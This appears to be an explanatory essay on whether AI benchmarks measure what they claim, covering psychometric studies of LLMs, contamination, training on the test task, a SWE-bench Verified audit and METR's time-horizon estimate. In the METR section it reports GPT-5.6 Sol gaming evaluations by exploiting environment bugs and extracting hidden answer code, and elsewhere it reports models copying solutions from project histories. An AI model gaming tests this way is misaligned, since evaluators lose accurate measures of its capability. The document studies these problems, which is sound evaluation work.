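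in GPT-4. (The 0.64 is the error variance among people, 1 − 0.60².) If GPT-4 were equally open-minded in every run, the loading would be zero. GPT-4 did in fact vary very little on some items. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 because it gave the same answer every time.

Lack of variation probably isn't the whole explanation. In earlier experiments, researchers created more variation by giving the model different personas or choosing its first answer at random, and they still didn't find invariance. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is debatable. The result is a good reason not to interpret GPT-4's answers by human norms. We can infer much less from it about whether a test designed for language models could measure differences between them.

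Invariance can also fail between two language models. Suppose both would get 60% of new chemistry questions right, but one has seen the benchmark's questions in training and scores 85% on them. The models then have the same capability but different scores. Sühr and colleagues think researchers cannot assume invariance between models, because developers train them on different data and prepare them to different degrees for particular tasks.

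### Questionnaires about prejudice and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as an individual. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and ran each model five times. They also had 150 Americans answer the original and reworded items.

Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items, but much less consistent when the answer options were in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

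The scores still correlated as psychological theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Models with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, none of these correlations is very secure. Two unrelated rankings of 17 models would show a correlation of at least 0.47, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

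Jung and colleagues then compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behaviour on other tasks. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, and counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with this behaviour. On the tests of sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get better scores. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and community in its letters for women.

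Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics may trigger safeguards that a request to write a letter does not. If so, differences in sexism scores partly reflect differences in safeguards, and a developer could improve a model's score without changing the letters it writes.

Each questionnaire was compared with only one task, so the mismatch between scores and behaviour doesn't show that the scores measure nothing. The sexism questionnaire might be a valid test of a model's willingness to endorse sexist statements. But under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, the correlations among the questionnaires would have counted as evidence that they were valid, even though the scores failed to predict behaviour.

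### Fifty-six benchmarks and the names on them

Most AI benchmarks ask models to solve problems rather than describe themselves, so safeguards may matter less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai and colleagues, is the largest check of whether such benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 benchmarks of capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 of safety, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

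The studies used convergent and discriminant evidence. If benchmarks measure distinct capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. But benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same one, with summarization the main exception.

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two models from item response theory, one that gives each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gives it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

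| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both on refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| One on refusing harmful requests, one on wrongly refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

If the reasoning benchmarks shared a distinct ability, separate abilities should have helped more for a mixed pair than for two reasoning benchmarks, but they helped slightly less. The last row suggests that the method can detect a real difference, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

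The way a benchmark assigns scores also mattered. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal agree when they share a concept or a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they defined format only by whether a benchmark uses another language model as the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske had warned psychologists about the same problem with questionnaires.

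One question in BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model with a stereotyped view of men might choose the man, but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other benchmarks of bias. Improving a model's reasoning might therefore raise its BBQ accuracy without making it less biased, and a company that reports only this score might mistake the gain for progress on bias.

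The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. But they don't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same capability. If developers improved both at about the same rate, two distinct capabilities with distinct effects would rank models in nearly the same order, just as height and shoe size would rank growing children. Desai and colleagues also say that they didn't remove the general factor that may influence scores on nearly every benchmark.

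### Economic benchmarks and release dates

Some leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether four of them measure anything that a general score misses. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 configurations, from 89 distinct models, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

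Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and used two tests. The structural test was whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Any two of the twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and one factor accounted for most of the variance. A standard rule keeps a second factor only if it accounts for more variance than it would in random data, and this one accounted for less (0.91 against 1.57). By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure anything distinct from the others.

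In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variance, compared with 80.8% for a prediction based on three factors. The three-factor prediction reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement was small but probably not due to chance. By this test, the benchmarks contain more information than a single score does.

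The two results can both be right, because a second factor may be too weak to stand out among 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. However, three factors gave better predictions than the average in linear models but worse ones when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

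A curve based on model release date alone accounted for about half of the variance in the dominant factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed the preset 15-point threshold, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The 0.1-point shortfall matters little, however, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points.

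Release date is only a proxy for what newer models tend to have, such as better data, better algorithms and more training, some of which presumably makes them more capable. Adjusting scores for release date can therefore remove the differences the benchmark is supposed to measure. Adjusting schoolchildren's vocabulary scores for age would have the same problem, because older children know more words. Zhu accepts this, and adds that a leaderboard can't show how much of the trend is real improvement.

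### Capability and model size

Model size raises a similar problem, because having more parameters may help a model reason but may also help it memorise. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for size, and tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks.

Models' scores on pairs of problem groups correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size left much of the correlation unexplained. A standard factor model had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. Size accounted for about 47% of the variance in that factor.

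Kearns then changed two things. In the new model, size affects several capabilities, and these affect the scores. The model also uses a curve instead of a straight line, as item response theory does, and allows for correct guesses. Kearns used the transformation

log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

apart from constants that set the scale. If guessing gets half the answers right, a rise from 75% to 90% counts as much as a rise from 90% to about 97%.

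The new model had no single dominant factor. Its largest factor was strongest on simple counting and reading tables, the second on sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third on tracking objects over several steps. Kearns concluded that including size had shown the general factor to be illusory. But results from a version with the curve and without size suggest a different explanation.

| Factor model | Shares of common variance for the largest factors |
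|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor broke up when Kearns introduced a curved relation between capability and score, and adding model size made almost no further difference. This suggests that whether a general factor appears can depend on the assumed shape of that relation. It would be odd for an attribute's existence to depend on such an assumption, so the result does not support the general factor.

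The new model's factors also predicted scores on problems that Kearns had held back, with an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but if the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time.

Kearns puts "causing" in scare quotes because the data are purely observational, and doesn't claim to have shown that capabilities cause scores. Model size probably has causal effects, since developers choose it before anyone tests the model. But it could raise scores by making the model better at reasoning, by helping it remember answers, or both, and subtracting the effect of size removes any gains from either.

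### Three explanations for one correlation

We would expect Kearns's average correlation of 0.64 if every group of problems had a loading of 0.8 on one common cause, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The calculation doesn't depend on what the cause is. The cause could be a reasoning capability that all the problems require. It could also be training computation, if developers who spend more on training get models that are better at many separate skills, or exposure to test items, if developers who collect more text from the internet also collect more questions and answers from every benchmark.

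Each explanation predicts the same correlations, so testing more models would make the estimate of 0.64 more precise without supporting one explanation over another. The explanations predict different results only when something changes.

| Change | If a reasoning capability is the cause | If computation improves separate skills | If exposure to items is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all models new questions of the same kind | Differences remain | Differences remain | Differences shrink |
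| Improve reasoning with the same amount of computation | Scores rise on all the benchmarks | Scores rise only for the skills trained | Scores stay the same |
| Remove the test items from the training text | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Scores fall |

The explanations can also be true together. More computation might produce a general reasoning capability, which raises all the scores. Computation would then be an earlier cause in the same chain rather than a competing explanation.

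Developers can look for exposure to test items by searching their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from twelve groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. Such a search can find copied questions in the new training tasks, but not in the text the model was trained on earlier.

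### Training for the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the test items, much as schools teach exam technique. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term "training on the test task" for the growing practice of including task-relevant data in a model's initial training. They don't regard this as misconduct, unlike training on the test items, but they argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

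On MMLU, newer models appeared to outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers adjusted for differences in preparation by training the models further on the test task before testing them. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same relation between computation and accuracy, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller scales. Many apparent cases of emergence, in which a capability seems to appear suddenly once models are large enough, also largely vanished.

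The study comes closer to testing causation than the others because the researchers changed the models instead of only comparing their scores. If the newer models' advantage disappears once all the models have practised, it probably didn't come from a general ability to get more out of the same computation.

It is harder to decide whether practice is a rival cause or part of the capability. Practice may make a model better at taking tests, by teaching it how to lay out its answer to a multiple-choice question, or it may teach the model chemistry, which a chemistry test ought to reflect. The adjustment equalises both kinds of preparation.

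*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. It compares base models with versions that received additional training in reasoning. In a direct comparison, the additional training raised performance by an average of 27.07%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to familiarise the base models with the test task. Most of the advantage disappeared, and the base model outperformed several of the versions with additional training.

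Models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which had learned from the output of a stronger model, consistently kept an advantage. The researchers think this kind of training may improve reasoning itself. This is roughly what a defender of reasoning benchmarks would hope for, since some of the difference remains even after reducing differences in a plausible rival cause. But the remaining difference might have another cause, such as knowledge the models picked up from the stronger model.

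### An experiment with four copies of a model

To separate capability from exposure, researchers could change each independently. The following experiment is hypothetical, and its scores are invented. Researchers start with four identical copies of a language model and a benchmark of 500 arithmetic word problems that take one to six steps to solve. Two copies receive capability training and the other two don't. This training explains how to break a calculation into steps, using different stories, numbers and answer formats from the benchmark's. Researchers also include the benchmark's questions and answers in the training data of one copy from each pair. They add unrelated text so that every copy gets the same amount of training, and differences in computation can't explain the results.

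The table shows three possible sets of scores.

| Capability training | Exposure to test items | Capability matters | Only exposure matters | Exposure hides capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 70% | 41% | 70% |
| No | Yes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 76% | 91% |

If the training raised the score by 30 points in copies that hadn't seen the questions and by 25 points in copies that had, this would support the claim that differences in multi-step arithmetic ability cause differences in scores. But exposure to the questions would also add points, so the benchmark would still be a poor way to compare models from developers who weren't equally careful with their training data.

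If only exposure matters, capability training adds one point in either case, and seeing the questions adds 35. This would refute the causal claim for this model, provided that the training had worked. The researchers would need to check that separately, for example by having the copies explain each step of some new calculations. Without that check, the training might have failed, and the benchmark might have correctly shown no improvement.

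If having seen the questions hides capability, the arithmetic training would add 30 points to the scores of copies that haven't seen them, but only one point to the scores of copies that have. The benchmark would measure arithmetic among models that hadn't seen the questions and mostly memory among those that had. A copy that had only memorised the answers would score 90%, while a copy that had learned to calculate would score 70%. Borsboom could say that the benchmark is valid and that exposure makes it measure badly, but a buyer who knows only the scores would choose the wrong model.

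Even the first result wouldn't be conclusive, because the researchers control the training, not the capability. The explanations might have taught the model to write longer answers or to check its work. A theory of how the model solves the problems would help. If the training taught it to break calculations into steps, the gain should be much larger on five-step problems than on one-step problems. Equal gains on both would suggest that something else had improved. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other models and random training orders, since four copies could differ by luck.

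Ablation and transfer studies can add evidence about what the training changed. In an ablation study, researchers disable a component of the model and see which scores fall. In a transfer study, they check whether learning one task helps the model on another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports how often a fact that a model could already retrieve in one format also became retrievable in another by the expected point in training. The rate was 72.3% for multiple-choice questions but only 31.9% for sentence completion, which makes it doubtful that a single state of "knowing the fact" produces the answers in every format. Later training can also reveal differences in how models learned a skill. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared models drilled on a small set of problems with models that had seen many problems once. After a demanding round of further training on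 instructions, the drilled models lost an average of 39.7 percentage points more accuracy than the others.

Outside researchers can run the four-copy experiment on open models, but not on closed commercial models, because they don't control the training. They can still write new questions after a closed model's release and compare its scores on the old and new ones. If the model gets 90% on the old questions and 55% on new ones of the same difficulty, the most likely explanation is that it saw the old questions in training. If it gets 90% on both, they have largely ruled out memorised answers, but they don't know whether the score would rise if the model became better at multi-step arithmetic.

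## SWE-bench Verified judged by both standards, 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of how well language models fix faults in real software. AI companies regularly reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. Researchers have examined its tasks and scoring in enough detail to judge it by both Kane's approach and the causal definition.

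### What a model has to do

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a fault or missing feature that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that a programmer then resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. In one problem, the web framework Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break.

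Two sets of tests then check whether the patch works, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For the Django problem, such a test might check that the program refuses "anna" followed by a line break. The second set already passes and should still pass with the patch, so a patch that refused every username would fail it. The model doesn't see the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

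Some tests in the original SWE-bench (2023) rejected correct patches. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, and kept 500 for the Verified version. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that unfairly reject correct patches, but did not look for tests that accept incorrect ones.

### OpenAI's audit

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team checked any flaws the engineers reported. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

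| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for additional features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A problem from the project pylint shows the first kind of flaw. Its tests import `get_annotation`, a function written for the original patch. The description doesn't mention that name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy shows the second kind. The original patch fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

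A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, an average of about 470 problems. Even if it solved all 418 of the others, it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. This suggests that it had information about the tests or the original patches that the problem descriptions didn't contain.

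However, 83.6% is not a strict limit. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model might sometimes choose the required function name because it suits the rest of the code. Claude Mythos Preview also scored much higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro (77.8% against 53.4%) and SWE-bench Multilingual (87.3% against 77.8%). Remembered answers to SWE-bench Verified wouldn't directly explain those gains.

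There is also some evidence that unfair tests matter less than the audit implies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of three of the projects review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. The sample is small, though, and METR's reviewers looked at patches that had failed, many of which may have been wrong anyway, whereas OpenAI's looked for problems on which a correct patch could fail.

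### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

The researchers then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. Given only the identifier of the problem about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly quoted a comment from another patch. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given some away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

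These examples show that the models had seen at least some of the problems in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the locations of files up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for files from elsewhere. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the benchmark for problems that showed signs of memorisation and left them out of the main results for Claude Opus 4.7.

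### Kane's four inferences

Suppose a software company claims that a model with a score of 80% can fix about 80% of the bugs customers report, and plans to use the model's patches without programmer review. Under Kane's approach, the company would have to defend each step in its reasoning from the score to this plan.

The first step is scoring, and the tests pass some incorrect patches and fail some correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed, then generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from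 the original human patch, which does not necessarily make them wrong.

A score of 80% means that 400 of 500 patches passed. If 19.78% of those are wrong, only about 321 are correct, or 64%. If instead all 400 are correct and the tests rejected a correct patch for each of the 82 flawed problems, 482 are correct, or 96%. With both kinds of error, about 403 are correct, or 81%, so the original score could be about right even if the tests had misjudged 161 patches.

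The next step is to generalize from these 500 problems to similar ones. A score of 80% has a small standard error from chance alone, about 1.8 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that the problems are independent of the model, as Freiesleben and Zezulka require, and they aren't if the model saw the answers in training. The problems also come from only 12 projects, all public and written in Python.

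METR's study bears on the third step, from passing tests to being useful to programmers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

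METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable patches. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers rejected some patches for reasons such as poor style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better. But the company planned to use patches without review, and the study gives it good reason not to.

The company's claim therefore fails Kane's standard, although a weaker claim might meet it. OpenAI thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024. If one model scores 30% and another 70%, flaws of the size OpenAI found probably can't explain the difference, unless the second model was trained on far more of the answers. A difference between 79% and 81% means very little.

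### The causal definition

To apply the causal definition, we first have to name the attribute. The obvious candidate is the ability to repair software from a description of the problem. This ability clearly exists if it means a disposition to write working patches, but the causal definition requires something that produces those patches.

A plausible account is that the model reads the bug report, finds the relevant code, works out why it fails and writes a change. If the change is correct, the tests pass and the score goes up. A model that gets better at any of these steps should fix more bugs. This account is more specific than most accounts of "reasoning", but it describes several abilities, and it's not clear that they form a single attribute.

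Statistics give some support for a single dimension. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a Rasch model fitted to the results of 134 systems. The model gives each system one ability and each problem one difficulty, and it predicted held-out results with an AUC of 0.941. Some of this accuracy must come from the problem difficulties, though, because knowing that a problem is very hard is enough to predict that most systems will fail it. The ability in the model could also partly be a tendency to remember answers.

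The main defects count against the benchmark by both standards, for somewhat different reasons:

| Defect | On Kane's approach | On the causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct patches | The scoring inference fails | Better repairs don't always raise the score |
| Tests accept wrong patches | The scoring inference fails | Patches can raise the score without repairing anything |
| The model saw the answers in training | The result may not generalise to new problems | Memory is a rival cause |
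| The model looks up the human fix during the test | The score doesn't reflect the intended task | Access to the answer is a rival cause |
| A different harness changes the score | The result may not hold in other software | The harness is a rival cause, unless the ability belongs to the model and harness together |

The last two have happened in practice. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its evaluators delete the project history that follows each report, because it contains the human solution. In February 2026 they also upgraded their harness, testing environment and limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

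Yet the benchmark might still be valid by the 2004 definition. If an ability to repair software exists, differences in it very probably cause some of the differences in scores, since most of the problems seem sound. Borsboom could say that the benchmark measures the ability, but badly. The two standards therefore identify mostly the same defects but can lead to opposite verdicts, because the 2004 definition applies to the benchmark itself and the other standard applies to the company's claim.

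### If the defects were repaired

Repairing such a benchmark has been difficult. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited the 731 problems in its public version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a human-supervised automated process identified 200 broken problems and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

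*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, is a more thorough repair. Its developers fixed or removed 480 of the 731 problems and now test every patch in a fresh copy of the software, where a model can't have tampered with anything outside the patch. The best systems solve almost all the problems. But the original solutions are older than the models, and the developers acknowledge that they can't prevent models from memorising them in training.

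Suppose developers solve this too, by writing new problems that no model has seen, with tests that accept every correct patch and no others. Models A and B each score 70%. Kane would presumably allow the company to conclude that both will fix about 70% of similar faults, as long as it uses them in the same way.

A and B might still differ in an important way despite their equal scores. Suppose A finds the faulty code 95% of the time and, when it does, writes a correct change 74% of the time. B finds it 74% of the time and, when it does, writes a correct change 95% of the time. Both solve about 70% of the problems, since 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 0.70. If the company gives them a search tool that always finds the faulty code, A will solve 74% and B 95%.

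A causal theorist could say that the benchmark measures two abilities at once, or that its score is a composite that measures neither separately. On Kane's approach, the company would need evidence about the two abilities only if it made a claim that depended on them, such as a prediction about the search tool. So even if the problems were perfect, the two sides could agree about what the company should expect from each model and still disagree about whether the 70% is a measurement.

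### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, depends even more on how evaluators score the answers. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It doesn't indicate how long the model can keep working, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 60% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon between those two lengths. The halfway point is about 11.3 hours on a scale where each doubling of time counts equally.

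In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

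| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The longer estimates are so uncertain partly because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

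If the horizon estimates how well Sol can do tasks honestly, each rule depends on an assumption that might be wrong. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task properly, although it may just have found cheating easier. Counting it as success treats finding the hidden answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but it may have cheated precisely on the tasks it couldn't do. Harding and Sharadin would have some reason to discard the attempts, since they count only outputs directed at the task.

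It is unclear whether a time horizon measures an attribute. In the Rasch model, a system's ability equals the difficulty of the problems it solves half the time. If the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for models, a time horizon is an ability estimate in hours. It could then be a measurement in Borsboom's sense, provided a single ability produces the model's successes.

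But tasks that take people equally long can be difficult for different reasons. One ten-hour task might involve making the same small change in several hundred files, while another might involve finding a single obscure bug. A model that always succeeds at the first kind and never at the second will have a longer horizon if METR includes more tasks of the first kind. The MMLU average similarly depends on how many law and chemistry questions the test contains. Until someone shows that different collections of tasks give roughly the same horizons, it seems best to treat the time horizon as a constructed index.

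An index can still be useful, because METR can apply the same tasks and rule to every model, and anyone who knows the rule can interpret the result. All three of Sol's figures could be correct if the horizon is an index, since they would measure different things, but at most one can be close to the truth if it is an attribute. In this case, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

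### What a benchmark report would have to contain

These two cases suggest what developers would have to report to show that a benchmark meets the causal criterion and measures its attribute reasonably well:

1. What the attribute is, in what sense it exists, and whether it belongs to the model alone or to the model with its harness.
2. A theory of how the attribute leads to correct answers, specific enough to predict which problems a weaker model will fail.
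3. An experiment that changes the attribute and its main rivals separately, like the one with four copies of a model, and an independent check that the attribute really changed.
4. An estimate of how much each known rival cause affects the scores, including memorised answers and the choice of harness.
5. How often the scoring rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones.
6. How evaluators score cheating and other doubtful cases, with the results under other reasonable rules.

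Kane would probably also ask for most of the fourth, fifth and sixth items. OpenAI's audit supplies parts of the fourth and fifth, and METR's report on Sol is a good example of the sixth. The second and third items are the most distinctive requirements of the causal view, and neither the audit nor METR's report meets them. They are also likely to be expensive, because someone has to train several versions of a model and work out how each one solves the problems.

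### Ranking and prediction instead of measurement

Some researchers would say benchmarks don't need to meet these demands. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Hardt describes benchmarking as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing one. For this, they mainly need to know which model is better. A benchmark could underestimate every model by ten points and still rank them correctly.

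ImageNet supports this view, since its rankings stayed the same when researchers collected new photographs. But when Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Errors preserve a ranking only if they affect the models in roughly the same way. An evaluator who only wants a ranking still has to check whether some models have seen more of the answers than others, or write more wrong patches that weak tests accept.

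Other researchers use benchmarks to predict how a model will do elsewhere. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines when such predictions are justified, using an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations alone don't determine what color to expect of an emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, a model's correct answers to legal questions might show general legal reasoning, or only skill with questions that come with the relevant text. Both descriptions fit the test results but lead to different predictions about how the model would do at research in a law library.

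Reynolds calls a prediction projectible when the evidence justifies extending the result to the new cases. His main point is that two well-supported steps don't necessarily make a well-supported argument. In symbols,

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

where Warr means that the evidence justifies an inference, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the first inference followed by the second. To find gaps between the steps, he compares five features of each study. For the software company, the comparison might look like this:

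| Feature | SWE-bench Verified | METR's review | The company's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under study | A model with a harness | Patches from five models | A commercial programming tool |
| Cases | 500 problems from 12 projects | 95 of those problems, from three projects | Faults in the company's own software |
| Conditions | No feedback from maintainers | No feedback from maintainers | Customers may supply more details |
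| Outcome | The tests pass | A maintainer would accept the patch | The software works for customers |
| Period | Any model that developers submit | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Whatever model the tool uses now |

The first two columns fit together fairly well because METR used some of the same problems, but the company can't draw conclusions about its own software from either without further evidence. It could instead test the tool on a hundred faults in its own software. Reynolds notes that such a local study may replace the benchmark rather than build on it. The company wouldn't have to decide whether the model has an ability to repair software, and Reynolds says his kind of audit can go ahead whether a claim about capability is "supported, rejected, or omitted".

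A causal theorist would reply that prediction is not measurement, as Borsboom argued about composite scores. This objection is partly about what the word "measurement" means, and a company that only wants working patches can reasonably ignore it.

The reply is stronger when circumstances change. Suppose benchmark scores have predicted models' success at the company because larger models do better at both. A developer then trains a model on the benchmark's answers, and its score rises from 70% to 90% while its success rate at the company stays at 50%. Someone who knew only the correlation would have expected an improvement at the company, but knowing that memorization also affects scores would have led them to check for it first.

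Reynolds answers this by asking evaluators to use background knowledge to identify differences that could make a prediction fail, and to meet stricter requirements when they make causal claims. But that background knowledge will often be about causes. An evaluator can predict a model's performance without a full theory of its abilities, but needs to know enough about what produces the scores to recognise when an old correlation may no longer hold.
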